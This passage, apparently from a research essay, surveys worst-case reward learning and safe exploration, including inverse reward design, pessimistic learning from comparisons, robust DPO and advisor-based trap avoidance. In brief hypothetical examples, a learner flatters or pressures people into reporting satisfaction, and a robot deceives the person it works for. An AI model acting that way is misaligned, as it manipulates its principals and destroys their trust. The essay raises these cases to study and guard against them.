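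Kosoy gives several reasons for wanting this. One is that a useful guarantee should hold in the actual world, while a guarantee about the expected value of a hidden reward averages over possible worlds. Another is that different agents observe different things, so if rewards depend only on observations, we can't state that a person and a machine want the same outcome.

The ontology has to meet conflicting demands. It should allow for anything the learner might observe, because the world may not fit the designer's description of it. But the reward must remain learnable and should not reduce to a function of the observations. According to a later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy has found a way to construct many ontologies that satisfy these conditions. The agenda also proposes extending partial monitoring's classification to problems with states, because ruling out irreversible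 mistakes is not enough to make a hidden reward learnable. These are research directions, and the agenda does not prove a regret bound for them.

The robust bounds that followed don't fill this gap. Kosoy's 2024 thesis, Appel and Kosoy's general theory, and Kosoy and Pathak's efficient algorithm all allow partial hypotheses but require a known reward. The 2019 theorem covers hidden rewards only if one of the ordinary hypotheses is true.

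The existing bounds can still give a guarantee about a hidden reward if the designer knows an observable quantity that never overstates it on average. Suppose the person says after each round whether they are satisfied, and the true reward is 1 if they are and 0 otherwise. When satisfied, they may say anything, but when dissatisfied, they claim to be satisfied at most 10% of the time. If they report satisfaction in a fraction s of rounds, the fraction in which they are really satisfied is at least (s − 0.1)/0.9, so reports of 82% imply at least 80%. The learner can count each positive report as 1 and each negative report as −1/9, which averages to this lower bound, and apply any robust algorithm that suits the problem. The algorithm's regret bound then gives a lower limit on real satisfaction.

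This guarantee can be weak. If an option satisfies 90% of people, only half of them might say so, perhaps because they rarely give praise. The learner could then prefer an option with 60% positive reports, which guarantees only that at least about 56% are satisfied. The 10% limit also has to hold for every option the learner might try, including those that flatter or pressure people into saying they are satisfied.

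## How do existing reward-learning methods use the worst case?

Several methods for learning rewards from people already optimize for the worst case. Some keep every reward function that fits the evidence, and others keep a set of populations whose preferences may differ from those in the training data. They then choose the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set. Building the set still requires assumptions about people, and the guarantees hold only if the set contains the true reward function or population.

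### Questions that shrink the worst case

People find it hard to put an exact number on every action in every state. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start instead with an upper and a lower bound on each reward and narrow the bounds with yes-or-no questions, such as "is this action worth at least b here?" The set R contains every reward function within the current bounds. Their program picks a policy by minimax regret:

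min over π, max over r in R of [ (best achievable value under r) − (value of π under r) ].

If this number is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ, provided the true reward function is in R. The program can therefore stop querying once δ is small enough.

The program asks about rewards that are still uncertain and that affect either the current policy or the rival policy that could outperform it by the most. Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. On average, the program needed fewer than 100 questions to find a policy that was certain to be optimal. By then the bounds had shrunk to only 68% of their original total width, so many of the rewards were still highly uncertain. A larger problem, assigning computing resources to servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret was close to zero after 200 questions, which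 covered about 12% of the combinations. A version that planned by maximin asked about 68% of them and did worse.

Maximin takes much less computation than minimax regret. Exact minimax regret was feasible only for small problems, though an approximation took less than three seconds per policy in the server problem.

The method assumes that the person answers correctly. If an action is worth 0.7 and the person mistakenly says it is worth less than 0.5, the program permanently discards the true reward function, and δ is no longer a guaranteed bound. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

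### A stated reward as evidence

Inverse reward design treats the reward function a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She forgets that the robot might meet lava. Her training environment has none, so any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour there, and the number she happened to write down carries no information about how she values lava.

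Their model treats Alice as a Boltzmann chooser of reward functions:

P(stated reward w̃, given true reward w) ∝ exp(β · G(w̃, w)),

where G(w̃, w) is how much true reward a robot would earn in the training environment by pursuing w̃. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over true reward functions, which stays wide for anything the training environment lacked. The robot draws a sample from this posterior and takes the path with the best worst case over the sample. Maximizing expected reward would waste the effort, because it leads to the same plan as using the average reward function and being certain of it.

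In simulations where lava covered 5% of the test map, the cautious robot drove into lava less often than a robot that simply optimized the stated reward. It still did better when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers for each patch of ground. The task became much harder for every method when the designer defined the reward through a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets.

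Maximin alone is not enough here, because rewards have no natural zero. Suppose the robot must either cross a field or wait, and the sample contains two reward functions.

| | Value under r₁ | Value under r₂ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Under maximin, the robot waits. Subtracting 5 from both values under r₁ and 1 from both values under r₂ leaves each function preferring the same option by the same amount. But crossing is now worth 0 under both functions, while waiting is worth −2 under r₁ and 1 under r₂, so under maximin the robot crosses. No behaviour could show which version is correct, because adding a constant to a reward function never changes which option it favours.

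The designer has to pick a reference point, a situation whose value is set to zero under every candidate reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three. If the reference is the starting position, an unsure robot stays where it is. If it is the average behaviour in training, the robot falls back on what is familiar. The third option compares each path with the other paths available under the same reward function. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expect the right choice to depend on the case.

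Minimax regret doesn't need a reference point, because it compares each option with the best one under the same reward function. Adding a constant to either reward function leaves the largest regret above at 1 for crossing and 2 for waiting. But minimax regret does depend on the reward functions' scale, which the learner can't infer from choices alone unless it knows β. If we multiply r₂ by 3, the largest regret from crossing rises to 3, so the robot waits.

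The robot can look for the worst sampled reward function for a whole path or separately at each step. The stepwise version is more cautious, but it worked better in the experiments. A small sample is likely to contain one function that penalizes lava and another that penalizes a second hazard, but perhaps none that penalizes both. The follow-up paper *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares using the worst of 100 sampled reward functions with penalizing variance.

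Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They also say the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward function. Their model of the designer assumes random mistakes, so it doesn't cover systematic ones.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does not model the designer. It assumes only that the true reward has a given correlation with the stated one, and plans for the worst reward function that fits. This assumption allows for many kinds of mistake in the stated reward, but even a high correlation does not rule out disasters. Suppose we measure the correlation over the behaviour of some reference policy. The true reward could match the stated one except on an action that the policy takes once in 10,000 steps, where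 it is ten standard deviations lower, and the correlation would still be about 0.995. A worst-case planner therefore has good reason to avoid actions that the reference policy rarely takes. But the designer must choose the correlation without seeing the true reward, and the guarantee fails if the true reward is outside the resulting set.

### Every reward that explains the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning usually picks one reward function out of many that explain the behaviour equally well. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that keep them all. The feasible reward set contains every reward function, with values between −1 and 1, that makes the observed person's policy optimal. Each member has the form

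r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(next state)] − A(s, a).

V can be any function of the state and the time step that is zero after the last step. Its terms telescope, so it changes no decision, like the function Φ in Skalse and Abate's argument about discounting. A is a penalty that is zero for every action the person takes and zero or more for every other action. So behaviour shows that the chosen actions are at least as good as the others, but not how much better they are. The set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere.

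Metelli and colleagues measure how much data it takes to estimate this set to within ε. That means every reward function in the true set is within ε of one in the estimate, and the reverse. The learner may visit any state, see what the person does there and try any action. With S states, A actions and H steps, any method that succeeds with probability 1 − δ needs on the order of

(H³·S·A / ε²) · (S + ln(1/δ))

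samples, and sampling everything equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. For 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 200 million, ignoring constants.

Learners that can't choose which data to collect also depend on how well their data cover the relevant behaviour. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) cites a bound on the order of H⁴·S²·C*/ε² for a closely related target, where C* grows as this coverage gets worse. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), researchers have instead shown how to learn the tightest possible subset and superset of the feasible set from fixed data.

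The feasible set changes only slightly if the learner is slightly wrong about how the world works, but this stability comes from the fact that the set allows many kinds of reward. Someone deciding which of two rooms to enter might pull a lever instead of tossing a fair coin. If the lever leads to the left room 51% of the time, she may prefer that room, but if it does so 49% of the time, she may prefer the right one. A learner that allows rewards only for rooms would therefore reverse its conclusion after a tiny error about the lever. Metelli and colleagues' feasible set avoids this because it also allows for her liking to pull the lever.

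Planning for the worst case over the set of possible reward functions in a new environment requires a limit on the size of the rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that without a limit, the largest regret can be infinite for every policy, because a reward function that made all policies equally good in the old environment can create arbitrarily large differences between them in the new one. With a limit, the worst-case regret is finite but depends on a number the designer chose. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the learner choose the environments in which it watches the expert, to find a reward function with a small worst-case loss after transfer. The method assumes that the reward is linear and that the expert behaves optimally in every environment.

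That last assumption makes these methods fragile, because the learner treats any action the person takes even once as optimal. A Boltzmann chooser takes every action with some positive probability, so the feasible set for such a person contains only reward functions under which no action is better than any other. This set excludes the person's real reward function unless the person is indifferent between all actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) lets the learner also watch imperfect experts, which requires more data, but it still includes an optimal expert.

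### Lower bounds from comparisons

Methods that learn from comparisons expect people to make mistakes. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that people choose between two answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. Their learner works from a fixed set of n comparisons:

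1. It finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable.
2. It draws an ellipsoid around them that contains the true weights with probability 1 − δ.
3. It values each policy at its lowest reward over the ellipsoid, measured from a reference point v, and picks the highest.

Learning theorists call this rule pessimism. If the true weights are in the ellipsoid, the chosen policy is worth at least its lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of any target policy. The chosen policy is therefore worse than the target by at most the amount by which the learner underestimated the target. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, the data have to cover only the target well, not every policy the learner might have picked.

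Up to a constant and a small correction term, Zhu and colleagues bound the loss by

√( (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²·n) ) · ‖Σ^(−1/2)·(φ* − v)‖.

The second factor measures coverage. φ* is the average feature vector of the target policy, and Σ measures how often and how strongly the compared answers differed in each feature. If the target policy relies on a feature tested in only one comparison in a hundred, this factor is about ten times as large as it would be if every comparison tested it, and the learner needs a hundred times as much data to compensate.

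The constant γ shrinks as the possible rewards get larger. For rewards between −5 and 5, 1/γ is about 150, which multiplies the required data by more than 20,000. This happens because people almost always choose the better answer when the difference in reward is large, so their choices reveal little about the size of that difference.

An ordinary learner, which simply trusts the fitted weights, can fail however much data it has. Suppose A and B appear together in nearly all of n comparisons, and each comparison has a 1/n chance of including a bad answer C instead of one of them. C then has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once. If C wins that comparison 10% of the time, the fitted model ranks it above everything else, so the ordinary learner picks C in at least 3.7% of cases even when n is a billion. The pessimistic learner would avoid C because its lower bound is very low. Zhu and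 colleagues prove that in one problem with four actions, the ordinary learner's expected loss never falls below 0.1, while the pessimistic learner's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Zhu and colleagues also use a reference point, v, because comparisons provide information only about differences in value. In their example, two answers have the features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them doesn't test the first feature, so the learner can't bound the value of either answer on its own. With the second answer as the reference point, subtracting its features from the first answer's leaves (0, 1), which the comparisons do test. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

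Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to arbitrary classes of reward functions, including neural networks. Their set contains every reward function that fits the choices nearly as well as the best-fitting one. If the reference point is the average reward of the behaviour in the data, then with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as that behaviour. Finding the policy is computationally hard in general, so they propose a practical approximation.

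They also show that learning from comparisons of whole action sequences requires much better data coverage than learning from rewards for single steps. If, at every step, the target policy takes some action twice as often as it appears in the data, it can produce some 20-step sequence 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often. They prove that good coverage of each step can still leave a loss that no amount of data removes.

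This may be a serious obstacle for language models. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) cites an earlier training run in which the trained model gave its answers, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times the probability that the original model gave them. It concludes that the coverage term probably becomes extremely large in realistic cases. Developers commonly penalize a model for moving away from its starting point, and Zhu and colleagues see their theory as justifying this practice.

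Both guarantees assume that the model class contains the true reward function and the way people actually choose. In Xing's example of limited attention, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited data ranks B above A even though A is better. More comparisons would shrink the ellipsoid around the wrong weights, and the pessimistic learner would confidently recommend B.

### Training for a different population

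Recent work on language models applies the worst case to the data instead of the reward. Most of it builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. DPO raises the probability of the answer people chose relative to the one they rejected, using the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate by how much.

The comparisons may not represent the model's later users or their questions. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) therefore minimizes the highest loss over all data distributions within a distance ρ of the training distribution. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose 95% of the training questions concern programming, with an average loss of 0.2, and 5% concern medicine, with an average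 loss of 1, so the overall loss is 0.24. If ρ is 0.1 and only the mix of topics can change, the worst mix has 15% medical questions and a loss of 0.32, so improving the medical answers matters three times as much as it did under the training mix.

The paper proves that its training procedure converges for a simple class of policies. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that this guarantee concerns optimization, and gives an analysis that applies to any procedure that can minimize the robust loss.

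*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) considers the worst case only for people's preferences. It argues that more data will reduce uncertainty about the questions and answers, which developers can control, but probably not uncertainty about which answer people really prefer.

Suppose 70% of people choose the first answer in a comparison, and the set allows the true share to be anything from 55% to 85%. Ordinary DPO would fit log-odds of 0.85 in favour of the first answer. The robust version uses the worst case, 55%, and fits log-odds of 0.20. If the set instead runs from 45% to 85%, the best worst-case choice is log-odds of exactly zero, which keeps the original model's relative preference between the two answers. Robustness therefore weakens what the model learns from doubtful comparisons, but it never reverses the majority's preference. If most people favour the worse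 answer because of a shared bias, robustness can at best prevent the model from learning anything from their choices.

*TPO* (2026) combines several of these sets to allow for changes in the mix of groups, in the questions each group asks and in each group's preferences. Within a group, the set is rectangular, so the adversary can pick the worst preferences separately for each question and pair of answers, then the worst mix of questions. This makes the calculation manageable but permits combinations that no real population would show.

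A model with a low robust loss predicts people's choices well across a range of populations, but those choices may not reflect what people value.

### When someone tampers with the answers

In a preference bandit, or dueling bandit, the learner offers two options in each round and sees which one the person prefers. Its regret for the round is the best option's reward minus the average reward of the two offered. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) adds an adversary who can reverse the person's answer in C of the T rounds. It assumes that the true preferences follow a reward that is linear in the options' known features.

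Any learner's regret must grow with C. If a person prefers A to B 60% of the time, the adversary can make the answers look like fair coin tosses by reversing one in six of those that favour A. This takes an average of one reversal every ten rounds, so 1,000 reversals can hide the preference from the learner for about 10,000 rounds.

However, an adversary with a fixed budget can only delay learning. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) proves that regret grows more slowly than T whenever C does, provided one option beats every other in the uncorrupted preferences. The majority-vote learner from the previous section would recover too. If the person picks the better option 60% of the time, that option's lead grows by an average of 0.2 votes per choice. Each reversal reduces the lead by 2 votes, so C reversals delay the learner by about 10·C choices.

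Human biases keep affecting answers, however many are collected. If someone is better off with A but picks it 45% of the time, their answers look like those of a person who picks A 60% of the time and has at least 15% of the answers reversed. C is then at least 0.15·T, so a bound that grows with C no longer guarantees that average regret will shrink.

### When the model of the person is wrong

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) finds a worst case much like Skalse and Abate's. But it also gives conditions under which the error in the inferred reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model of the person, and supports this with simulated and human data.

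In simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), using the wrong model of a person's irrationality did far more harm than differences between types of irrationality that the learner modelled correctly. One simulated person looked at most four steps ahead, so they headed for a nearby reward without seeing a distant one. A learner that assumed Boltzmann choices concluded that the nearby reward was almost as good as the distant one, or better.

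*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys peanuts in flashy packaging because they couldn't properly assess a cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like flashy packaging. In extreme cases, this kind of mistake moves the learner towards the opposite of the true reward.

A designer could respond by adding several models of the person to the set. But if the same choices imply opposite values under different models in the set, no learner can guarantee doing better than chance, as with the "at least 40%" and "at most 60%" hypotheses in the previous section.

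| Method | Random mistakes by people | A bounded number of corrupted labels | A wrong model of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-regret elicitation (Regan and Boutilier) | No; one wrong answer can exclude the truth | No | No |
| Inverse reward design (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | Yes, if the designer errs as the model assumes | Not applicable; the evidence is one stated reward | No |
| Worst case over correlated rewards | Yes, if the assumed correlation holds | Not applicable; it uses no labels | Yes, if the assumed correlation holds |
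| Feasible reward sets (Metelli and colleagues) | No; every observed action must be optimal | No | No |
| Pessimistic learning from comparisons (Zhu and colleagues; Zhan and colleagues) | Yes, if choices follow the assumed formula | No guarantee | No |
| Distributionally robust DPO | Yes | Partly, if the set allows for changed preferences | Only for predicting choices, and only within the set |
| Preference bandits with adversarial labels | Yes | Yes, at a cost that grows with their number | No, if the bias affects a fixed share of choices |
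| Majority vote with partial hypotheses | Yes | Yes, after a delay | Yes, if people pick the better option at least 60% of the time |

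## What does worst-case planning give up, and what if a mistake cannot be undone?

An agent that plans for the worst case gives up reward whenever the worst case does not happen. The loss may be small if the set of possibilities is narrow. But if the set is wide enough, every option looks catastrophic and the rule no longer helps the agent choose.

Suppose a home-care robot can stay in its dock or fetch a patient's medicine. Its designer can't exclude the possibility that a moving robot knocks over a lamp and starts a fire, so the set includes distributions under which a fire is certain if the robot moves. The lower expectation of fetching the medicine is then 0. Staying in the dock is worth 0.1 because the patient sometimes manages alone, so the robot never moves. If the designer also concedes that the dock's charger could start a fire, staying is worth 0 too, and the robot's choice becomes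 arbitrary. Small differences between disasters can also determine the choice. If waiting by the front door would save 0.01 of value in a fire, the robot would always wait there instead of fetching the medicine.

Experience might not make the planner less cautious. If the set allows the future to differ from the past, a thousand trips without a fire are compatible with a fire on the next one, and a person who planned this way would also never cross a road, however many times they had done so safely.

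### What a prior over laws can fix

Infra-Bayesians reply that the agent spreads a prior over many laws, and Murphy controls only what each law leaves open. Suppose one law permits anything once the robot leaves its dock, while another limits the chance of a fire to 1% per trip. A successful trip is worth 1, and staying in the dock is worth 0.1 under both laws. If the second law has weight w, the robot values a trip at 0.99·w, so it goes whenever w is above about 0.101. It will go even if nearly 90% of the weight is on the first law, under which a trip could be ruinous. That law has little influence because the robot can't guarantee itself more than 0.1 under it.

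Evidence can't rule out the permissive law, because that law is true whatever happens. But a learner with low robust regret has to do nearly as well as every true law guarantees. The robot will eventually get nearly 0.99 a day if the 1% law is also true, the class is learnable, and a fire wipes out only that day's reward.

This answers the objection in its simplest form, but the designer still has to write the laws and choose the weights. If all the laws are too wide, none of them guarantees anything useful. If the designer includes a law that limits the risk to 0.1% when it is really 5%, the robot can discover the mistake only by starting fires. Gathering evidence of safety is also slow. It takes about 300 uneventful trips before a risk of 1% per trip becomes implausible (0.99^300 is about 5%), and about three million for a risk of one in a million.

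Ordinary Bayesian agents can also refuse to explore, like the player in matching pennies who considered it too dangerous to try anything other than heads. But a Bayesian designer has to assign the danger a high probability to cause this, while an infra-Bayesian designer can cause it just by leaving the probability of danger unspecified.

In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi calls the provable general guarantees for infra-Bayesian learners "pretty weak", though he finds it plausible that the theory brings us closer to better ones. The later regret bounds still take the class of laws as given.

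### A bandit with a hidden catastrophe

Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward caution gives up in an experiment called a trap bandit. Agents choose between two arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. One arm gives the reward of 1 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agents don't know at first which is which. In a safe world, this is all they need to learn. In a risky world, each pull of the 70% arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1000.

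The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent has no such probability and lets Murphy choose whether it is. All the agents share an ordinary prior over which arm gives more reward. The infra-Bayesian agent and the greedy Bayesians always pull the arm that currently looks best, while other Bayesians use Thompson sampling. Regret here is ordinary regret, measured against the best policy for the true world.

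| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian with Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian with Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
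| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian with Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian with the wrong prior, and exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior. But its median regret is about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian when most worlds are safe.

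The figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. That arm then yields 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull on average, 9.6 less than the other arm. A regret of 9.6 therefore corresponds to one pull of the trapped arm, and 609.6 to about 63 pulls. The Bayesian with the wrong prior apparently keeps pulling until a catastrophe shows that the world is risky. Agents that pulled the trapped arm in all 100 rounds have the highest regret, 960, even though most of them never hit a catastrophe, because regret counts expected losses.

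In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. The agent learns which arm has the higher reward but then avoids it because that arm could be trapped, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Its robust regret is close to zero, because a law that allows both kinds of world guarantees only 0.3 per round. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that regret remains linear and that their implementation handles only small hypothesis spaces and problems without states.

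### How the result depends on one probability

An agent that knows which arm gives the higher reward gains 0.4 per pull by choosing it, but loses an average of 10 per pull if the world is risky. A greedy agent should therefore choose it only if the probability of a risky world is below 4%. (An agent that planned all 100 rounds in advance would accept a risk of up to about 6%, because it could stop after the first catastrophe.) The Bayesian's 1% prior is below this threshold, so it chooses the arm even when most worlds are risky. With a 5% prior, it would have been cautious too.

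The infra-Bayesian agent's caution depends on the same threshold. In the experiment, its credal set allowed any probability of a risky world from 0 to 100%. If the set had run only from 0 to 3%, the agent would have pulled the arm with the higher reward. Only the top of the range matters here, so a designer who can't say how probable the danger is must still decide whether that probability could exceed 4%.

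When 1% of worlds are risky, an agent that pulls the better-paying arm until a catastrophe happens loses about 609 in each risky world, or about 6 per run averaged over all worlds. An agent that avoids the arm loses about 40 per run. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, pulling the arm would lose about 63 per run and avoiding it would be better, but a Bayesian with the correct 1% prior would then avoid it too. No agent can do better on average than a Bayesian that has the right probabilities and plans well, so worst-case planning is worthwhile only if the designer's probabilities may be badly wrong.

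A Bayesian agent can make lasting mistakes when the true environment is missing from its hypothesis class, even if the class is learnable and none of its hypotheses contains a trap. Matolcsi describes such an agent in an environment that ignores its actions, where the observations happen to spell out a message in Morse code. The message promises a large reward on a certain date if the agent keeps taking an action that reduces its reward in the meantime. When the date arrives, the agent receives only an apology and a new promise. Its prior gives fairly high weight to hypotheses in which such promises are true, and every other hypothesis makes the message extremely unlikely, so the agent complies again and again for a substantial part of its life.

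### Mistakes that end the experiment

The agents in the trap bandit can choose differently and keep playing after a reward of −1000. However, a trap usually means an irreversible transition after which good outcomes can no longer be reached, and this rules out ordinary regret bounds.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* illustrates this with two environments. In the first, action A leads to a state with a low reward forever, say 0, and action B to one with a high reward forever, say 1. In the second, the two actions are swapped. Over T rounds, a learner's expected regrets in the two environments add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more, as in the "hopeless" problem with hidden rewards. This learner finds out immediately which action was better, but can no longer use what it has learned.

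Partial hypotheses don't remove the difficulty. If one law covers both environments, the learner can again have zero robust regret by tossing a coin, which guarantees an average of 1/2 per round but half the time leaves it in the bad state forever. If a third action guarantees 0.6, a worst-case planner will choose it, which may be sensible but involves no learning. Matolcsi writes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good model of what an agent should do when there may be traps, and that providing one is not a goal of infra-Bayesianism.

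Learning theorists usually exclude traps, which are mistakes that cannot be undone. Some assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the environment after each one or ignore the lasting effects of earlier mistakes when they calculate regret. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms designed for low regret in a wide range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but not when an algorithm has to learn during real surgery or while controlling a real spacecraft because no simulator is accurate enough. The robust bounds for problems with states also rely on resets or exclude traps.

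Traps are especially common when the environment contains other agents because, as *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes, they have memories. If a robot deceives the person it works for and she finds out, it can't return to a state in which she has never had a reason to distrust it.

A Bayesian agent can still try to maximize expected reward when there are traps, but what it does depends heavily on its prior. Even approximating the best policy is also NP-hard with a small number of deterministic hypotheses, each with few states. One of the agenda's proposals is to let the agent run programs and learn from their outputs. Running most programs does no irreversible harm, so the agent could use trial and error on calculations and apply the results to plans it can't safely test.

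### Asking an advisor

An agent can also avoid traps by asking someone who knows where the traps are. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act itself or hand the decision to an advisor, who acts in its place. The agent then sees what the advisor did and what state followed.

Kosoy requires that in every state the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some constant ε. An advisor can meet these conditions and still make poor decisions. In a bandit problem without traps, for example, someone who picks arms at random qualifies if ε is small enough. The agent therefore can't get low regret by delegating every decision, and has to learn to do better than its advisor.

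Each of the agent's N hypotheses describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. The algorithm starts with equal weights on all of them and repeats the following steps:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and follows that hypothesis's optimal policy for L rounds.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action in this state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, it acts. If the advisor would never take the action under one of them, it delegates.
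3. It updates the weights on everything it sees, and discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η.

The check works because, under every hypothesis, the advisor takes only safe actions. An action that the advisor might take under all the remaining hypotheses is therefore safe under all of them. When the agent delegates instead, it has a good chance of ruling out a hypothesis. Under the hypothesis that the agent drew, the advisor takes the proposed action with a probability above ε, but under some other hypothesis, the advisor never takes it. If the advisor takes the action, that other hypothesis is false.

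In the example with two environments, the advisor takes B in the first environment and A in the second. The agent delegates once, sees which action the advisor takes, and needs no more help.

### The bound and its assumptions

Suppose the agent discounts the future so that it cares about roughly the next H rounds, and divide regret by H so that it lies between 0 and 1. Averaged over the hypotheses, Kosoy's bound is a constant times

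ηN + τ/L + √(L·ln N / (η·H)) + (L·ln N / (η²·H)) · (1/ε + A),

where A is the number of actions and τ measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be. The first term covers the risk that the agent discards the true hypothesis and then walks into a trap. The second covers the cost of changing plans every L rounds, and the last two cover the cost of learning and asking for help. A lower threshold η reduces the first term but increases the last two. If η shrinks in proportion to H^(−1/4) and L grows in proportion to H^(1/4), all four terms shrink at the same rate, H^(−1/4).

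The number of times the agent delegates, or asks for help, grows as H^(1/4), where H is its horizon. If the horizon becomes sixteen times as long, the bound on average regret halves and the number of delegations about doubles. The fraction of decisions on which the agent needs help therefore approaches zero as the horizon grows.

The bound is weak in absolute terms. For a guarantee that holds under each hypothesis separately, it also grows with N^(3/2), so it is uninformative until H is at least on the order of N^6. With a thousand hypotheses, that is 10^18 rounds. Kosoy leaves to future work bounds that depend on the numbers of states and actions instead of N. The theorem covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must set η and L for a particular horizon.

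Realizability is needed again, in a demanding form, because one of the hypotheses must be true of both the environment and the advisor. Suppose the real advisor never lifts a patient alone, because this would injure the patient, but every hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of doing so. Under every hypothesis the advisor takes only safe actions, so lifting the patient alone is safe under all of them. The robot therefore lifts the patient alone without asking.

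The requirement that the advisor never enter a trap also rules out a Boltzmann advisor wherever traps exist, because the Boltzmann model of human choice gives every action a positive probability. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defends theorems of this kind because they reduce the problem to becoming confident in their assumptions. But it compares their limits to those of a provably secure protocol, which can't protect a user whose password is their birthday.

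A partial hypothesis could weaken the assumption about how the advisor behaves. For example, the agent could assume only that the advisor avoids traps and has at least a 10% chance of taking an optimal action in every state, whatever happened before. It could then restrict itself to actions it has seen the advisor take in the same state. With ten states, 66 delegations in each would show it an optimal action in all ten with a probability of at least 99%. The agent would not need a theory of how the advisor decides, but it would have to start again in every new state, which is impractical in a room with 10^20 states.

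Kosoy also assumes that the reward is a known function of the state, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that still has to learn what people value.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2020) combine a human mentor with worst-case planning. Their agent takes its most probable models of the world, enough to cover a chosen share of its posterior, and plans for the worst case among them. A larger share makes the agent more pessimistic. Since a pessimistic agent would rarely explore, it sometimes defers to the mentor and learns from the results. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it defers falls to zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. The mentor doesn't have to act optimally, but the agent is only guaranteed to match the mentor,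 whereas Kosoy compares her agent with the best possible policy. The true environment must again be among the agent's models.

### Starting from what is already safe

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* outlines a method called "expanding safety envelope" that needs no advisor on call. The agent starts with at least one action that it knows to be safe in every state it can reach through such actions. Trying these actions may teach it that others are safe, and trying those may reveal still more. For example, a robot might first carry plastic cups to learn how firmly it grips, and therefore whether it can carry glass. The benchmark is the best policy that uses only actions whose safety the agent can discover in this way. The agenda presents this as a research direction and does not prove a theorem about it.

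The method depends on hypotheses that connect the outcome of one action to the safety of another. Suppose the robot has two hypotheses that agree about everything on the ground floor, but in one the staircase holds its weight and in the other it collapses. The robot can't learn which is true from anything it does on the ground floor, so it never goes upstairs. If a law leaves the effects of every untried action open, the robot never tries any of them. The wide sets that paralyse a worst-case planner would therefore also prevent its list of safe actions from growing.

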